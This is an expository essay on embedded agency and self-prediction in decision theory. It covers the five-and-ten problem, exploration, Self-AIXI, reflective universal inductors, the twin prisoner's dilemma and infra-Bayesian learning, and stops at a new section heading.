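In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves asks whether accuracy is the right standard when beliefs affect what they are about. In one of her cases, a man is about to leap over a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence, so every degree of confidence is a fixed point. In another, a woman can see a child playing in front of her, while other children wait in a summerhouse and read her mind. If she gives probability $q$ to the presence of the child she sees, each of the others will come out with probability $1-q/2$.

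With ten children in the summerhouse, she is less accurate overall if she believes what she sees. If $q$ is 1, she is right about the child in front of her, but each of the others has a 50% chance of coming out, so her expected squared error is $10\times0.25=2.5$. If $q$ is 0, she is wrong about the visible child but can be certain that the other ten will come out, so her total error is only 1. To minimize total error, she would have to deny what she plainly sees. Demski cites Greaves's paper when he warns that a measure of accuracy that works in ordinary cases probably can't be used unchanged in self-referential ones.

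In a 2018 essay, *Bayesian Probability Is for Things That Are Space-like Separated from You*, Scott Garrabrant proposed using Bayesian probability only for things that neither affect the agent nor depend on what it does or believes. He calls these things "space-like separated" from the agent, a term borrowed from physics. The usual arguments for Bayesian probability compare different beliefs about a fact and assume that the fact stays the same whichever belief the agent adopts. The restaurant bill meets that condition, but the claim $C$ doesn't, so those arguments give Emmy no reason to treat $C$ in the Bayesian way.

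Many events are only partly separate from the agent. The forecast affects how many drivers stay away from the ring road but not whether a lorry breaks down there, and a jam depends on both. Garrabrant would split such an event into parts, though he acknowledges that this may not always be possible. The traffic service can do so if it knows how drivers react to each announcement. It can then assign an ordinary probability to the lorry breaking down and choose its announcement separately. The restriction leaves open what sort of belief Emmy should have about things she does influence, such as her own next action.

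## Agents that predict their own actions

Emmy's next action is part of the world she is trying to predict. Her model must include it for her to predict anyone who responds to her, but then she may know what she will do before she has decided. Demski and Garrabrant show that this knowledge can lead an agent to make an obviously bad choice.

### The five-and-ten problem

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and cares only about money. It should obviously take the ten. A common way to compare two actions is to work out what to expect given each one, using conditional probability:

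$$P(B\mid A)=\frac{P(A\text{ and }B)}{P(A)}$$

If the agent is certain that it will take the ten, it assigns probability zero to taking the five, so the formula gives 0/0 for every consequence of taking the five. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own source code is always in this position, because its action follows from the code.

An agent that relies on proofs doesn't have to divide by zero, but it can do worse. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent is a program A and its universe is a program U:

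```
A():
    look for proofs of "(A()=5 → U()=x) and (A()=10 → U()=y)"
    if one turns up with x greater than y, return 5
    if none does, return 10

U():
    return whatever A() returns
```

The agent and the universe are programs, and each can refer to the other's text, as the recursion theorem permits. The universe pays the value of the bill that the agent takes. For a limited time, the agent searches for proofs that taking the five leads to $x$ and taking the ten leads to $y$, where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10. It takes the five if it finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, and otherwise takes the ten. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the five, although one would expect it to find none and take the ten.

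The reason is a theorem of Martin Löb's. Write $\Box P$ for "$P$ is provable". The theorem holds that if a formal system can prove $\Box P\to P$, it can also prove $P$. Let $P$ be the sentence "if A takes the five, U pays 5, and if A takes the ten, U pays 0". The argument then has six steps:

1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof.
2. A's search finds the proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, A takes the five.
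3. U therefore pays 5, which makes the first half of $P$ true.
4. A doesn't take the ten. In logic, an "if" sentence with a false condition is true, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
5. $P$ is therefore true if it has a proof. Steps 1 to 4 use only the text of the two programs, so the formal system can follow them and prove $\Box P\to P$.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove $P$ itself. A finds this proof and takes the five.

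Everything the agent proves is true. "If A takes the ten, U pays 0" is true because A doesn't take the ten, just as "if Paris is in Peru, U pays 0" is true because Paris isn't in Peru. The agent goes wrong by treating such a sentence as information about what would happen if it took the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of such a sentence a spurious proof. Giving the agent more time to think doesn't help, because a longer search is more likely to find one.

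Changing the agent's default action wouldn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a different agent tries short proofs first and acts on the first one that compares the two bills. It takes the ten, because the straightforward proof that taking each bill yields its value is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too. If someone rewrites U as a complicated but equivalent program, the straightforward proof gets much longer and the spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

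People don't have this trouble. A woman who knows that she will take the ten might say that she would have to be blind to take the five. Her prediction is absurd but harmless, since she still takes the ten. The problem is also easy for anyone looking at it from outside, because they can imagine putting a different agent in A's place. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this already divides the world into an agent and a universe with a hole for an agent, and that making this division is most of the problem. An agent inside the world can't observe how the world would respond to a different agent.

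### Adding a little uncertainty

No physical agent can be completely certain of its next action, since its hardware might fail. Every action therefore has a probability above zero, and conditioning on one never means dividing zero by zero, but the agent's expectations may still be unreasonable.

In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent called Emmy almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged her circuits. If the left path leads to 5 pounds, the right path leads to 10, and a damaged Emmy would lose 50 pounds through other foolish acts, then she should expect 10 − 50 = −40 pounds given that she goes right. She therefore goes left. The forecast is accurate for the rare occasions when she goes right, but those occasions are all disasters only because she never goes right when she is healthy, and the forecast is the reason she doesn't.

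Uncertainty about the situation doesn't remove spurious proofs either. If an agent is 95 per cent sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, it can often apply the same faulty reasoning to that 95 per cent.

### Forced exploration

The agent could instead learn what each action leads to by sometimes trying it. Under a rule called epsilon-exploration, it takes each action with at least some small probability. Suppose Emmy wrongly believes that the ten-dollar bill is worthless, but the rule makes her take it one time in a hundred. After a thousand choices, she has taken it about ten times and found that it was worth ten dollars each time. She can then switch to taking the ten, although the rule will still make her take the five one time in a hundred, which costs her an average of five cents per choice.

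This works only if Emmy can't foresee when she is about to explore. If she can, she may conclude that the ten is valuable on exploration days and worthless on ordinary ones, and she will never have evidence against this. Demski and Garrabrant suggest preventing this by diagonalizing against the agent's own certainty, so that an agent too sure of its action takes a different one. If the rule takes effect above 99 per cent, a logical inductor's probability for the agent's usual action would approach 99 per cent, much as in the case of the friend with the brain scanner.

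Exploration can also give misleading evidence, because an action taken unpredictably may have different consequences from the same action taken habitually. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that explores this way applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants to hire someone who wouldn't steal. The interviewer may not mind a theft that happens only through rare random exploration, or may see no point in punishing it, so the agent could learn from exploration that stealing pays. If it then made stealing its normal policy, the interviewer would see this and hire somebody else.

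Limiting Emmy's knowledge of herself also doesn't stop other people from predicting what she will do and telling her. Suppose a reliable predictor is going to tell her whether she will visit the harbour café or the station café, and she would go to whichever one he names. Either forecast would be correct, so he can choose where she goes. She can prevent this by resolving beforehand to go to the harbour whatever he says, because then he can't truthfully predict the station.

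### Does deliberation exclude prediction?

Some philosophers think that Emmy shouldn't assign any probability to an action while she is still deciding whether to take it. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that it is absurd to have subjective probabilities for things one can bring about as one pleases. Isaac Levi defended the same view, often summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction". The view applies only to the choice Emmy is making now, so she can still predict what her friends will do, or what she will do next week.

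Their main argument concerns betting. If a person's probability for an event is the most she would pay for a ticket that pays one pound if the event happens, she should pay about twenty times as much for a ticket that pays twenty. But suppose Emmy can take either a five-pound note or a ten-pound note, and the event is that she takes the five. If the ticket pays 20 pounds, she can buy it, take the five and collect 25. She would otherwise have 10, so she gains as long as the ticket costs less than 15 pounds, or 75 per cent of what it pays. By the same reasoning, she would pay up to 1 pound for a ticket that pays 6, which is 17 per cent, and nothing for a ticket that pays 5 or less. Her prices depend on how much the ticket adds to the value of taking the five, and they don't measure any stable probability that she will take it.

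A second argument is that such probabilities are useless. To choose between the notes, Emmy has to know what each is worth, which doesn't depend on how likely she is to take it. Levi also argued that the advice to choose rationally would be empty if agents could predict their own actions. If Emmy is certain that she will choose rationally, and knows that the ten is better, she is certain that she won't take the five. On Levi's view, this means that taking the five is not an option for her, so she has nothing left to choose between. The same difficulty appears mathematically as the 0/0 in the five-and-ten problem.

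James Joyce replied in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions* (2002) that the betting argument relies on a flawed account of how to measure belief. The offer of a ticket gives Emmy a new reason to take the five, so the price she would pay reveals little about what she expected before the offer and doesn't show that she expected nothing. Joyce also held that an agent's beliefs about her own decisions are self-fulfilling, and that this explains why they seem paradoxical. Emmy doesn't need evidence from past choices to be confident that she will take the ten, because deciding to take it makes her belief true.

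In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz examined the betting argument and the claim that the probabilities an agent assigns to its own actions are useless, and concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. Alan Hájek went further in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), answering several of the main arguments for Levi's view and defending the use of these probabilities.

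An embedded agent has a further reason to side with the critics, because other parts of its world depend on what it does. Suppose Emmy's colleague orders a second coffee whenever he expects her to take a break. If she has no probability for taking a break, she has no obvious way to estimate the chance that he is ordering two coffees right now. However, the argument from uselessness is right that the probability that Emmy will take the ten shouldn't count for or against taking it, even though it belongs in her model of the world. The cosmic-ray case shows how hard it is to separate prediction from choice, because in that case an action's rarity determines what she expects to happen if she takes it.

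### Self-AIXI and joint AIXI

AIXI learns about its environment but has no beliefs about its own policy, the rule that determines its actions. Elliot Catt, Jordi Grau-Moya, Marcus Hutter and colleagues gave it such beliefs in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a Bayesian mixture over environments and another over the policies it might be following, which it uses to predict its own later actions. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, assuming that it will behave as predicted afterwards.

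Predicting its own actions can change what an agent should do. Suppose Emmy is deciding whether to promise a friend a report. The promise is worth 10 to her if she writes the report and −5 if she doesn't. If she planned as AIXI does, she would assume that she will make the best choice later, and would promise. But if she has kept only one such promise in five, the expected value of promising is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −2, so she would decline if she planned as Self-AIXI does.

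Self-AIXI can become more far-sighted as it learns about itself. At first it improves on its predicted behaviour by one step of planning. Its self-model then learns from the record of these improved choices and comes to predict them, so one further step of planning has the effect of two. Meulemans and colleagues report that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's unlimited planning under additional assumptions, including that its class of policies contains its own policy. The 2023 paper didn't construct such a class, but Meulemans and colleagues, and separately Wyeth and colleagues, have since done so using reflective oracles.

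Self-AIXI still treats itself as separate from the world. It uses its actions as evidence only about its own policy, and its observations as evidence only about the environment. If it played a game against an exact copy of itself, it would have to learn about the copy from scratch, because it would not use what it knew about itself as evidence about the copy.

Wyeth and Hutter study a more direct way of putting AIXI into its world. Their joint AIXI uses a single universal mixture to predict the whole history of alternating actions and observations, and chooses the action that looks best under that mixture. Many people had assumed this would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

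Joint AIXI's mixture can provably fail to learn a very simple environment, in which each observation is just a copy of the agent's last action. AIXI gives this environment a fixed positive weight, so the probability it assigns to the true observations never falls below that weight. Joint AIXI's mixture has no such lower bound, and on some sequence of actions the probability it assigns to the true observations shrinks to zero. On that sequence, its predictions of the next observation fall short of certainty by more than some fixed amount infinitely often.

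The failure arises because the universal mixture includes programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. For example, it might give 0.6 to the correct observation, 0.001 to the wrong one, and the remaining 0.399 to the history ending there. Normalization removes that last possibility by dividing the other two probabilities by their total, so the correct observation gets 0.6/0.601, or 99.8 per cent. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this change, the prediction of the next observation approaches certainty in every deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, whatever the actions are. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but leave the question open.

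The negative theorem is limited because it requires an adversary to choose the actions. No program can compute the sequence that defeats the mixture. Wyeth and Hutter allow for such sequences because joint AIXI's actions come from a process outside its own hypotheses, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them. But joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce such a sequence. Whether joint AIXI would behave well in reasonable environments is unknown.

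### Universes as hypotheses

Meulemans and colleagues also use one mixture for actions and observations, but they make sure that it includes the agent. Each of their hypotheses is a universe $\lambda$, which gives probabilities to the agent's actions as well as to what it observes. If $w(\lambda\mid h)$ is the agent's confidence in a universe after the history $h$, then taking the action $a$ changes it to

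$$w(\lambda\mid h,a)=w(\lambda\mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}$$

where $\rho$ is the average of all the universes, weighted by the agent's confidence in each. Universes that gave the action a high probability gain weight, and these may also make particular claims about the agent's surroundings. Its own behaviour can therefore teach it about other agents, and theirs can teach it about itself.

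$\rho$ gives the agent a self-model, $\rho(a\mid h)$, and an environment model, $\rho(e\mid h,a)$, which predicts the next observation $e$ given an action. An ideal planner uses only the environment model to search for the best policy, much as Spohn would recommend. More limited planners look $k$ steps ahead and use the self-model to predict their later actions, as Self-AIXI does with $k=1$. In both cases the agent has a probability for its present action but doesn't treat it as a reason to take that action.

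The gain in prediction comes from similarities between agents. Suppose a description of Emmy's policy takes 1,000 bits. If her opponent follows an unrelated policy of the same length, describing both takes about 2,000 bits, but if he is a copy of her, it takes little more than 1,000. An agent whose prior favours short descriptions therefore gives more weight to worlds with copies than it would if it kept its beliefs about itself and others separate. Meulemans and colleagues prove that connecting these beliefs makes predictions at least as good on average, when the average is weighted by the agent's prior. In a universe where the agents are less alike than the prior suggests, the predictions may be worse.

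### The reflective universal inductor

For these predictions to converge to the truth, the agent's class of universes has to include the one it lives in, which contains an agent that uses the mixture $\rho$. Adding the agent's policy to the list of hypotheses may not be enough, because this changes the mixture, which may change the best policy and make the listed one wrong. When two agents model each other, each correction to one agent's list can make the other's wrong again.

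Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a new relative of the reflective oracle, which they call a reflective universal inductor. Each universe is a program that can consult an oracle $\tau$ about the mixture of all such programs:

$$\rho=\sum_{M}2^{-K(M)}\,\lambda_M^{\tau}$$

Here $\lambda_M^{\tau}$ is the universe that program $M$ produces with the oracle's help, and $K(M)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $M$. A program can give the oracle a bit, a history and a fraction $p$, and the oracle answers whether $\rho$ gives that bit a probability greater than $p$ after that history. The answer may be random if the probability is exactly $p$, as with a reflective oracle. A program can find the probability to within a thousandth in about ten queries by repeatedly halving the range.

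The definition is circular, because the oracle's answers depend on $\rho$, which depends on programs that use those answers. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists, but they don't know whether there is only one. Given such an oracle, an agent that plans with $\rho$ is itself a program that consults the oracle, so the agent and any computable environment together form a universe with positive weight in $\rho$. Realizability then holds, and the agent's predictions converge to the truth about its surroundings, other agents of the same kind, and itself.

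Reflective oracles can support similar agents, and Meulemans and colleagues compare the two constructions. When a program runs forever without giving an answer, a reflective oracle may arbitrarily assign the missing probability to 0 or 1, which affects the predictions. The new inductor leaves the missing probability out, which brings it closer to Solomonoff's theory. But its oracle works for only one prior, so all agents that use it must start with the same beliefs, while reflective oracles allow agents with different priors to interact.

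The new oracle also limits how far ahead the agent can plan. Before a program outputs each bit, it must fix the number of queries it will make for that bit, so the agent can look only a chosen, finite number of steps ahead. The argument that Self-AIXI's short-range planning grows into long-range planning needs a technical condition, and Meulemans and colleagues report that mixtures like Solomonoff's don't satisfy it. They can prove that planning converges to nearly optimal if the agent keeps increasing the number of steps it looks ahead. But with two possible actions and two possible observations per step, planning ten steps ahead already means considering about a million continuations.

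### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Meulemans and colleagues' version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player gets one more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the opponent is an exact copy of the player, running the same program in the same situation.

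Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause. Emmy's choice doesn't affect her twin's, so under this theory she should defect. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what Emmy should expect given that she takes it. If she cooperates, she should expect her twin to cooperate too, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting only 1. Meulemans and colleagues' agents reason evidentially.

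They needn't know beforehand that they are twins. Suppose each gives a probability $q$ to facing a copy of itself, and otherwise thinks its opponent is unrelated and will cooperate with probability $c$. The two actions are worth

$$\text{cooperate: }2q+2(1-q)c\qquad\qquad \text{defect: }1+2(1-q)c$$

so cooperating is better exactly when $q$ is above 1/2.

In a repeated game where the agents care only about the current round, $q$ rises as they keep making the same choices. If they start with a probability $\alpha$ of facing a copy, then after $k$ rounds of mutual defection

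$$q=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)m_k}$$

where $m_k$ is the prior probability that an unrelated opponent would have defected in all $k$ rounds. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1, and $m_k$ starts at 1 and halves each round at first. After three rounds $q$ is 0.47, and after four it is 0.64. The twins therefore defect four times and cooperate from then on.

The two agents may also never cooperate. If the prior assigns a 20 per cent probability to unrelated opponents who always defect against a defector, $m_k$ never falls below 0.2, and $q$ never rises above 0.36. Both agents defect forever, and neither sees anything that contradicts its beliefs.

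Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simplicity supports a high $\alpha$, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents. This is a good reason to give each pair of identical agents more weight than each pair of different agents. But there are far more possible pairs of different agents, so their combined weight may be just as large. A preference for simplicity therefore guarantees some probability of facing a copy, but not necessarily enough to produce cooperation.

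The result also won't persuade a causal decision theorist, because Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential reasoning partly for the cooperation it allows. They show that a more conventional agent can also learn to cooperate if it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that its environment copies its actions. That agent falsely believes that its cooperation causes the other player's. Both agents can make the same predictions and choices, so neither can tell from playing the game which explanation is right.

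### Conditioning on actions never taken

Meulemans and colleagues require the mixture to give every finite history some positive probability, so their agents never have to divide zero by zero, as happens in the five-and-ten problem. The mixture can meet this requirement by including a hypothesis in which everything happens at random. This makes the agent's expectations well defined, but the cosmic-ray case shows that they can still be unreasonable.

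They prove that when agents see only part of what happens and have to learn the rewards, then for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, however bad, there are beliefs under which each agent is doing the best it can and never observes anything that contradicts them. For instance, an agent that believes any departure from its routine will be catastrophic never departs from it, and so never finds out whether the belief is true. Realizability ensures only that an agent learns the consequences of the actions it actually takes.

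The remedy is again exploration. These agents explore when they expect to gain more from the information than they lose by exploring, but an agent that expects a catastrophe won't. Meulemans and colleagues suggest more active methods such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. They leave it to future work to adapt these methods to agents whose beliefs about themselves are connected to their beliefs about the world. The security guard's problem would remain, since another agent might still treat an exploratory action differently from a habitual one.

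### Foundation models

Meulemans and colleagues also present their agents as an idealized model of AI agents built on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad collections of data. These models predict sequences of actions and observations. They estimate what follows given an action, and don't easily allow the kind of intervention that causal decision theory calls for, which is the other reason Meulemans and colleagues give for using evidential reasoning. They also use agents built from the same foundation model as one of their main examples of agents with similar policies.

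Meulemans and colleagues criticize the usual way of training agents that predict their own actions. Developers typically use the predictive model only as a starting point for a policy, then reinforce whatever earned rewards in the past. This works poorly when other agents are also learning, because the future then differs from the past. Meulemans and colleagues would have the agent use the model to predict how it and the other agents will change.

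The comparison suggests what to look for in real systems, but the theorems don't apply to them directly. A foundation model is not a Bayesian mixture over all programs, and nothing guarantees that its predictions accurately describe the agent that uses it.

### Self-knowledge with unlimited computation

These universal agents are uncertain about themselves in a limited sense. An agent that uses the reflective universal inductor doesn't know at the start which program produces its actions, and it learns this by watching what it does. But it never has to wait for a calculation, because it has an oracle. No program could do what this oracle does, by a diagonalization argument.

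Each answer to a query takes into account every program in an infinite list, including programs that simulate the agent itself, so a limit on queries is not the same as a limit on thinking time. Emmy has no such help, so even if she knew her own program exactly, she might learn what it decides only by running it. The theory gives her a consistent way to include her own actions in her model of the world, but it doesn't specify what probability to give them when she can't finish the calculation, or what to do if the true universe isn't among the few hypotheses she has room for.

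## Using sets of probabilities for what cannot be modelled

A Bayesian agent predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis even when none of its hypotheses is true. If the best hypothesis has prior weight $\pi$, the agent incurs at most $\log_2(1/\pi)$ bits of extra surprise. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI therefore predicts almost as well as any computable predictor, even if the world isn't computable. But its posterior may shift back and forth between hypotheses forever, and its probabilities may be badly calibrated. It may also misjudge averages, hidden variables and what causes what. The known proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability, meaning that one of its hypotheses is true.

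### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose Emmy watches a fair coin but has room for only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time and that it lands heads 60 per cent of the time. She starts with equal confidence in each. Her beliefs then swing as they did over the digits of π, because

$$\log_2\frac{P(60\%\mid\text{tosses})}{P(40\%\mid\text{tosses})}=(\text{heads}-\text{tails})\times 0.585$$

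The lead of heads over tails is a random walk that goes up or down by one with equal chance at each toss. It returns to zero infinitely often, but moves ever further from zero between returns. After 10,000 tosses, there is a 93 per cent chance that one side leads by at least ten. A lead that large makes Emmy at least 98 per cent sure of a false hypothesis.

If heads leads by 100, the better hypothesis has a total surprise of 10,265 bits, and Emmy's total is at most one bit higher. Someone who said 50 per cent every time would have a total of 10,000 bits. Emmy also said 50 per cent before the first toss, because her two hypotheses balanced, but updating by Bayes' law then moved her prediction away from the right answer.

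Her mistake can also cost her money. Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets on heads and on tails for 55 pence each, and a winning ticket pays a pound. Whenever one side leads by three or more, Emmy values a ticket on it at more than 55 pence, so she buys it and loses 5 pence on average. If she said only that the chance of heads lies between 40 and 60 per cent, and valued each ticket by its lowest chance of winning, she would value both at 40 pence and buy neither.

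### Choosing by the worst case

Imprecise probability represents a belief by a set of probability distributions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* lists uses of such models in statistics, psychology and economics. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), Isaac Levi gave the name "credal set" to a set of distributions that is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. Peter Walley built a general theory around these sets. A common rule for choosing with a credal set $\Psi$ is to value each option $f$ at its lowest expected value:

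$$\mathbb E_\Psi[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb E_\mu[f]$$

Suppose Emmy knows only that her chance of taking a break in the next hour is between 0.2 and 0.6, because her self-model leaves out whether she is tired. Somebody offers her two tickets at 30 pence each. One pays a pound if she takes a break and the other pays a pound if she doesn't. If $p$ is the chance of a break, her worst-case expected gains in pounds are

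$$\min_{0.2\le p\le 0.6}(p-0.3)=-0.1\qquad\qquad \min_{0.2\le p\le 0.6}\big((1-p)-0.3\big)=0.1$$

so she refuses the bet on a break and accepts the bet against it. A Bayesian who gave the break a 40 per cent chance would buy both. No single probability explains Emmy's valuations, since she values the first ticket as if $p$ were 0.2 and the second as if it were 0.6. The two tickets are worth 20 and 40 pence to her separately, but a pound together, because one of them is sure to pay.

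Many people choose in a similar way. In an experiment proposed by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People tend to prefer betting on the first urn, whichever colour wins. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) points out that Bayesian decision theory can't explain this, because somebody with no reason to favour either colour should give red a probability of 50 per cent in both urns. The worst-case rule does explain this preference, and the rule also follows from plausible axioms about preferences.

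### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, have been developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning with credal sets, since 2020. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* proposes that an agent that can't learn its whole environment should try to learn some of the environment's properties. For a stream of bits, one such property is that every second bit is 0. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions with that property, including many that no computer could generate. This hypothesis can be true even if something far larger than Emmy produces the other bits.

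A Bayesian hypothesis has to predict every bit, and its errors about some bits can make a Bayesian discard what it gets right about others. Suppose every second bit is always 0 and the others are 1 with probability 0.8. One hypothesis is certain of the zeros but gives the other bits a probability of 0.5, so it averages 1 bit of surprise per pair. Another gives each zero a probability of only 0.9 but is right about the other bits, so it averages 0.87. A Bayesian with only these two hypotheses comes to trust the second, and so keeps giving a probability of 0.9 to zeros that are certain. An infra-Bayesian can have a separate hypothesis that predicts only the zeros, which the other bits can't contradict.

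Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend this to agents that act. Their model $M$ gives each action $a$ a set $M(a)$ of distributions over what the agent may observe. An environment $\theta$ is consistent with the model if, after every history $h$ and for every action $a$,

$$\theta(h)(a)\in M(a)$$

The environment's distribution may differ each time and may depend on what the agent has done before. In one example, a household robot describes objects by single distributions and people by sets of distributions, because people may react to the robot in ways it can't foresee. Several models can be true of the same environment, some more detailed than others.

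Coarse self-models can be true in this sense as well. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introduction by Brittany Gelb, describes how an agent can merge detailed states, ignore what happens inside each group and still have guarantees about the full process. For instance, if Emmy's chance of taking a break is always between 0.2 and 0.6 an hour, her chance of working for three hours without one is between $0.4^3$ and $0.8^3$, or 6 and 51 per cent. This range is wide, but it contains the true figure. If she is tired on half her mornings, with a 0.6 chance of a break each hour, and rested on the rest, with a 0.2 chance, and stays that way until her first break, the true figure is 29 per cent. A model that used the average chance of 0.4 for every hour would give 22 per cent.

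### Updating without abandoning the plan

Updating each distribution in a set separately can lead an agent to abandon a good plan. Diffractor and Vanessa give an example in which the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in, and has no probabilities for them:

- **COPY** pays 1 if the agent names the side that landed, and 0 otherwise.
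- **REVERSE HEADS** pays 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, it pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

The best plan is to say "tails" every time, which earns an average of 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Naming the side that landed would earn 1 in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS.

Now the coin lands heads. This had a probability of one half in both environments, so the agent still can't rule out either one. If it considers only what happens from here, either answer earns 0 in one of the environments, and the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

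The remedy is to remember what the plan would have earned had the coin landed tails. Weighted by its probability, that is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding these amounts gives

$$\text{“heads”: }\min(0.5+0.5,\;0.25+0)=0.25\qquad \text{“tails”: }\min(0.5+0,\;0.25+0.5)=0.5$$

and the agent says "tails", as planned. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses therefore contain more than probabilities. Each member is a pair $(m,b)$, where $m$ is a distribution whose total may be less than 1 and $b$ is the reward from branches that didn't happen. The agent maximizes the lowest value of $m(U)+b$, where $m(U)$ is its reward $U$ weighted by $m$.

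This makes choices consistent over time, but it mixes beliefs with goals, because $b$ depends on what the agent wants. Emmy would also have to use some of her scarce memory to store the value of things that never happened.

### Worlds that respond to a policy

The same theory can represent a predictor who reacts to what an agent is going to do. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts 100 pounds in a closed box only if he expects Emmy to take that box alone. A second, open box always holds 1 pound. Diffractor and Vanessa represent this as a set of environments, one for each prediction. They add an imaginary rule that an agent who contradicts the prediction receives an enormous reward, which they call Nirvana.

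"Murphy", the name for whatever picks the worst environment, then always picks one where the prediction is correct. Emmy's worst case is therefore 100 pounds if she takes only the closed box and 1 pound if she takes both. She takes only the closed box, although nothing she does now changes its contents.

The method works only if the agent's actions can contradict the prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the first only if Emmy would take it alone when she sees it full. Murphy can show her an empty box, and nothing she does then contradicts a prediction about what she would do if it were full. Gelb's introduction covers this version and one with some random error, and states a theorem that guarantees good results under a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, the condition excludes worlds that depend on what the agent would do in situations that never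 arise.

Infra-Bayesian agents also don't assume that they can randomize in secret, an assumption that the forecasters who beat every sequence of outcomes needed. Diffractor and Vanessa treat a random number generator as another part of the environment, which may be biased or visible to others. This suits an embedded agent, since any random number generator it uses is part of the world.

### What such an agent can learn

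Appel and Kosoy compare an agent's reward with the best reward that a true model guarantees. Let $f^M(a)$ be the lowest expected reward that model $M$ allows for action $a$. Over $T$ rounds, the regret of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\max_{\theta\text{ consistent with }M}\left(T\cdot\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\right)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. Suppose a true model says that the ring road gives an average reward between 0.5 and 0.6, and that the old road gives between 0.3 and 0.9. The guaranteed reward is 0.5. An agent with low regret will average at least about 0.5, but it might take the ring road forever even if the old road would have given 0.9 every day. If the agent's class also contains a true model in which the old road gives at least 0.8, low regret on that model requires an average of about 0.8.

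They prove a general upper bound on regret and a weaker lower bound. The two don't match exactly, but together they determine which classes of models an agent can learn with regret that grows as a power of $T$ below 1. For problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, the regret over $T$ episodes is at most about

$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}$$

up to logarithmic factors. An agent that meets this bound needs a hundred times as many episodes to make its average shortfall ten times smaller. Under the best earlier bound it needed a thousand times as many. Part of the method imitates a prediction market, much as logical induction does.

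The guarantees provide little information about computing time. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match its regret. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* studies this question for repeated choices among options with uncertain rewards, where the learner has to discover the credal set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements planning with probabilities and offsets in a finite setting. The claimed advantage is in the worst case, which these agents optimize, so it isn't evidence that they do better under typical conditions.

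### Finding the agent's computation in the world

Emmy's model has to connect her thinking to the place in the world where it happens. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that keeps its self-knowledge separate from its hypotheses about the universe and links them with a "bridging hypothesis". They doubt that this is the right structure, and say that it isn't how we imagine babies learning.

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel proposed an alternative called infra-Bayesian physicalism. Kosoy discussed it in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of the AXRP podcast. In outline, each hypothesis describes the physical world and the results of computations, including the agent's own. A computation counts as running in the world if, roughly, the state of the world depends on its result. A calculator with a broken screen that always shows 7 is not adding 3 and 4, because it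 would show 7 whatever the sum was.

Suppose Emmy hasn't yet worked out which café she will choose. Her hypothesis can specify that a certain body walks to the harbour if her program returns "harbour" and to the station if it returns "station". This dependence places her program in the world without a separate rule to link the two. Because the hypothesis is a set, it can leave open both the result and most of the physical detail. However, the proposal assumes that she knows her own program, and representing the result in her model doesn't help her calculate it.

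### Ranges for self-undermining beliefs

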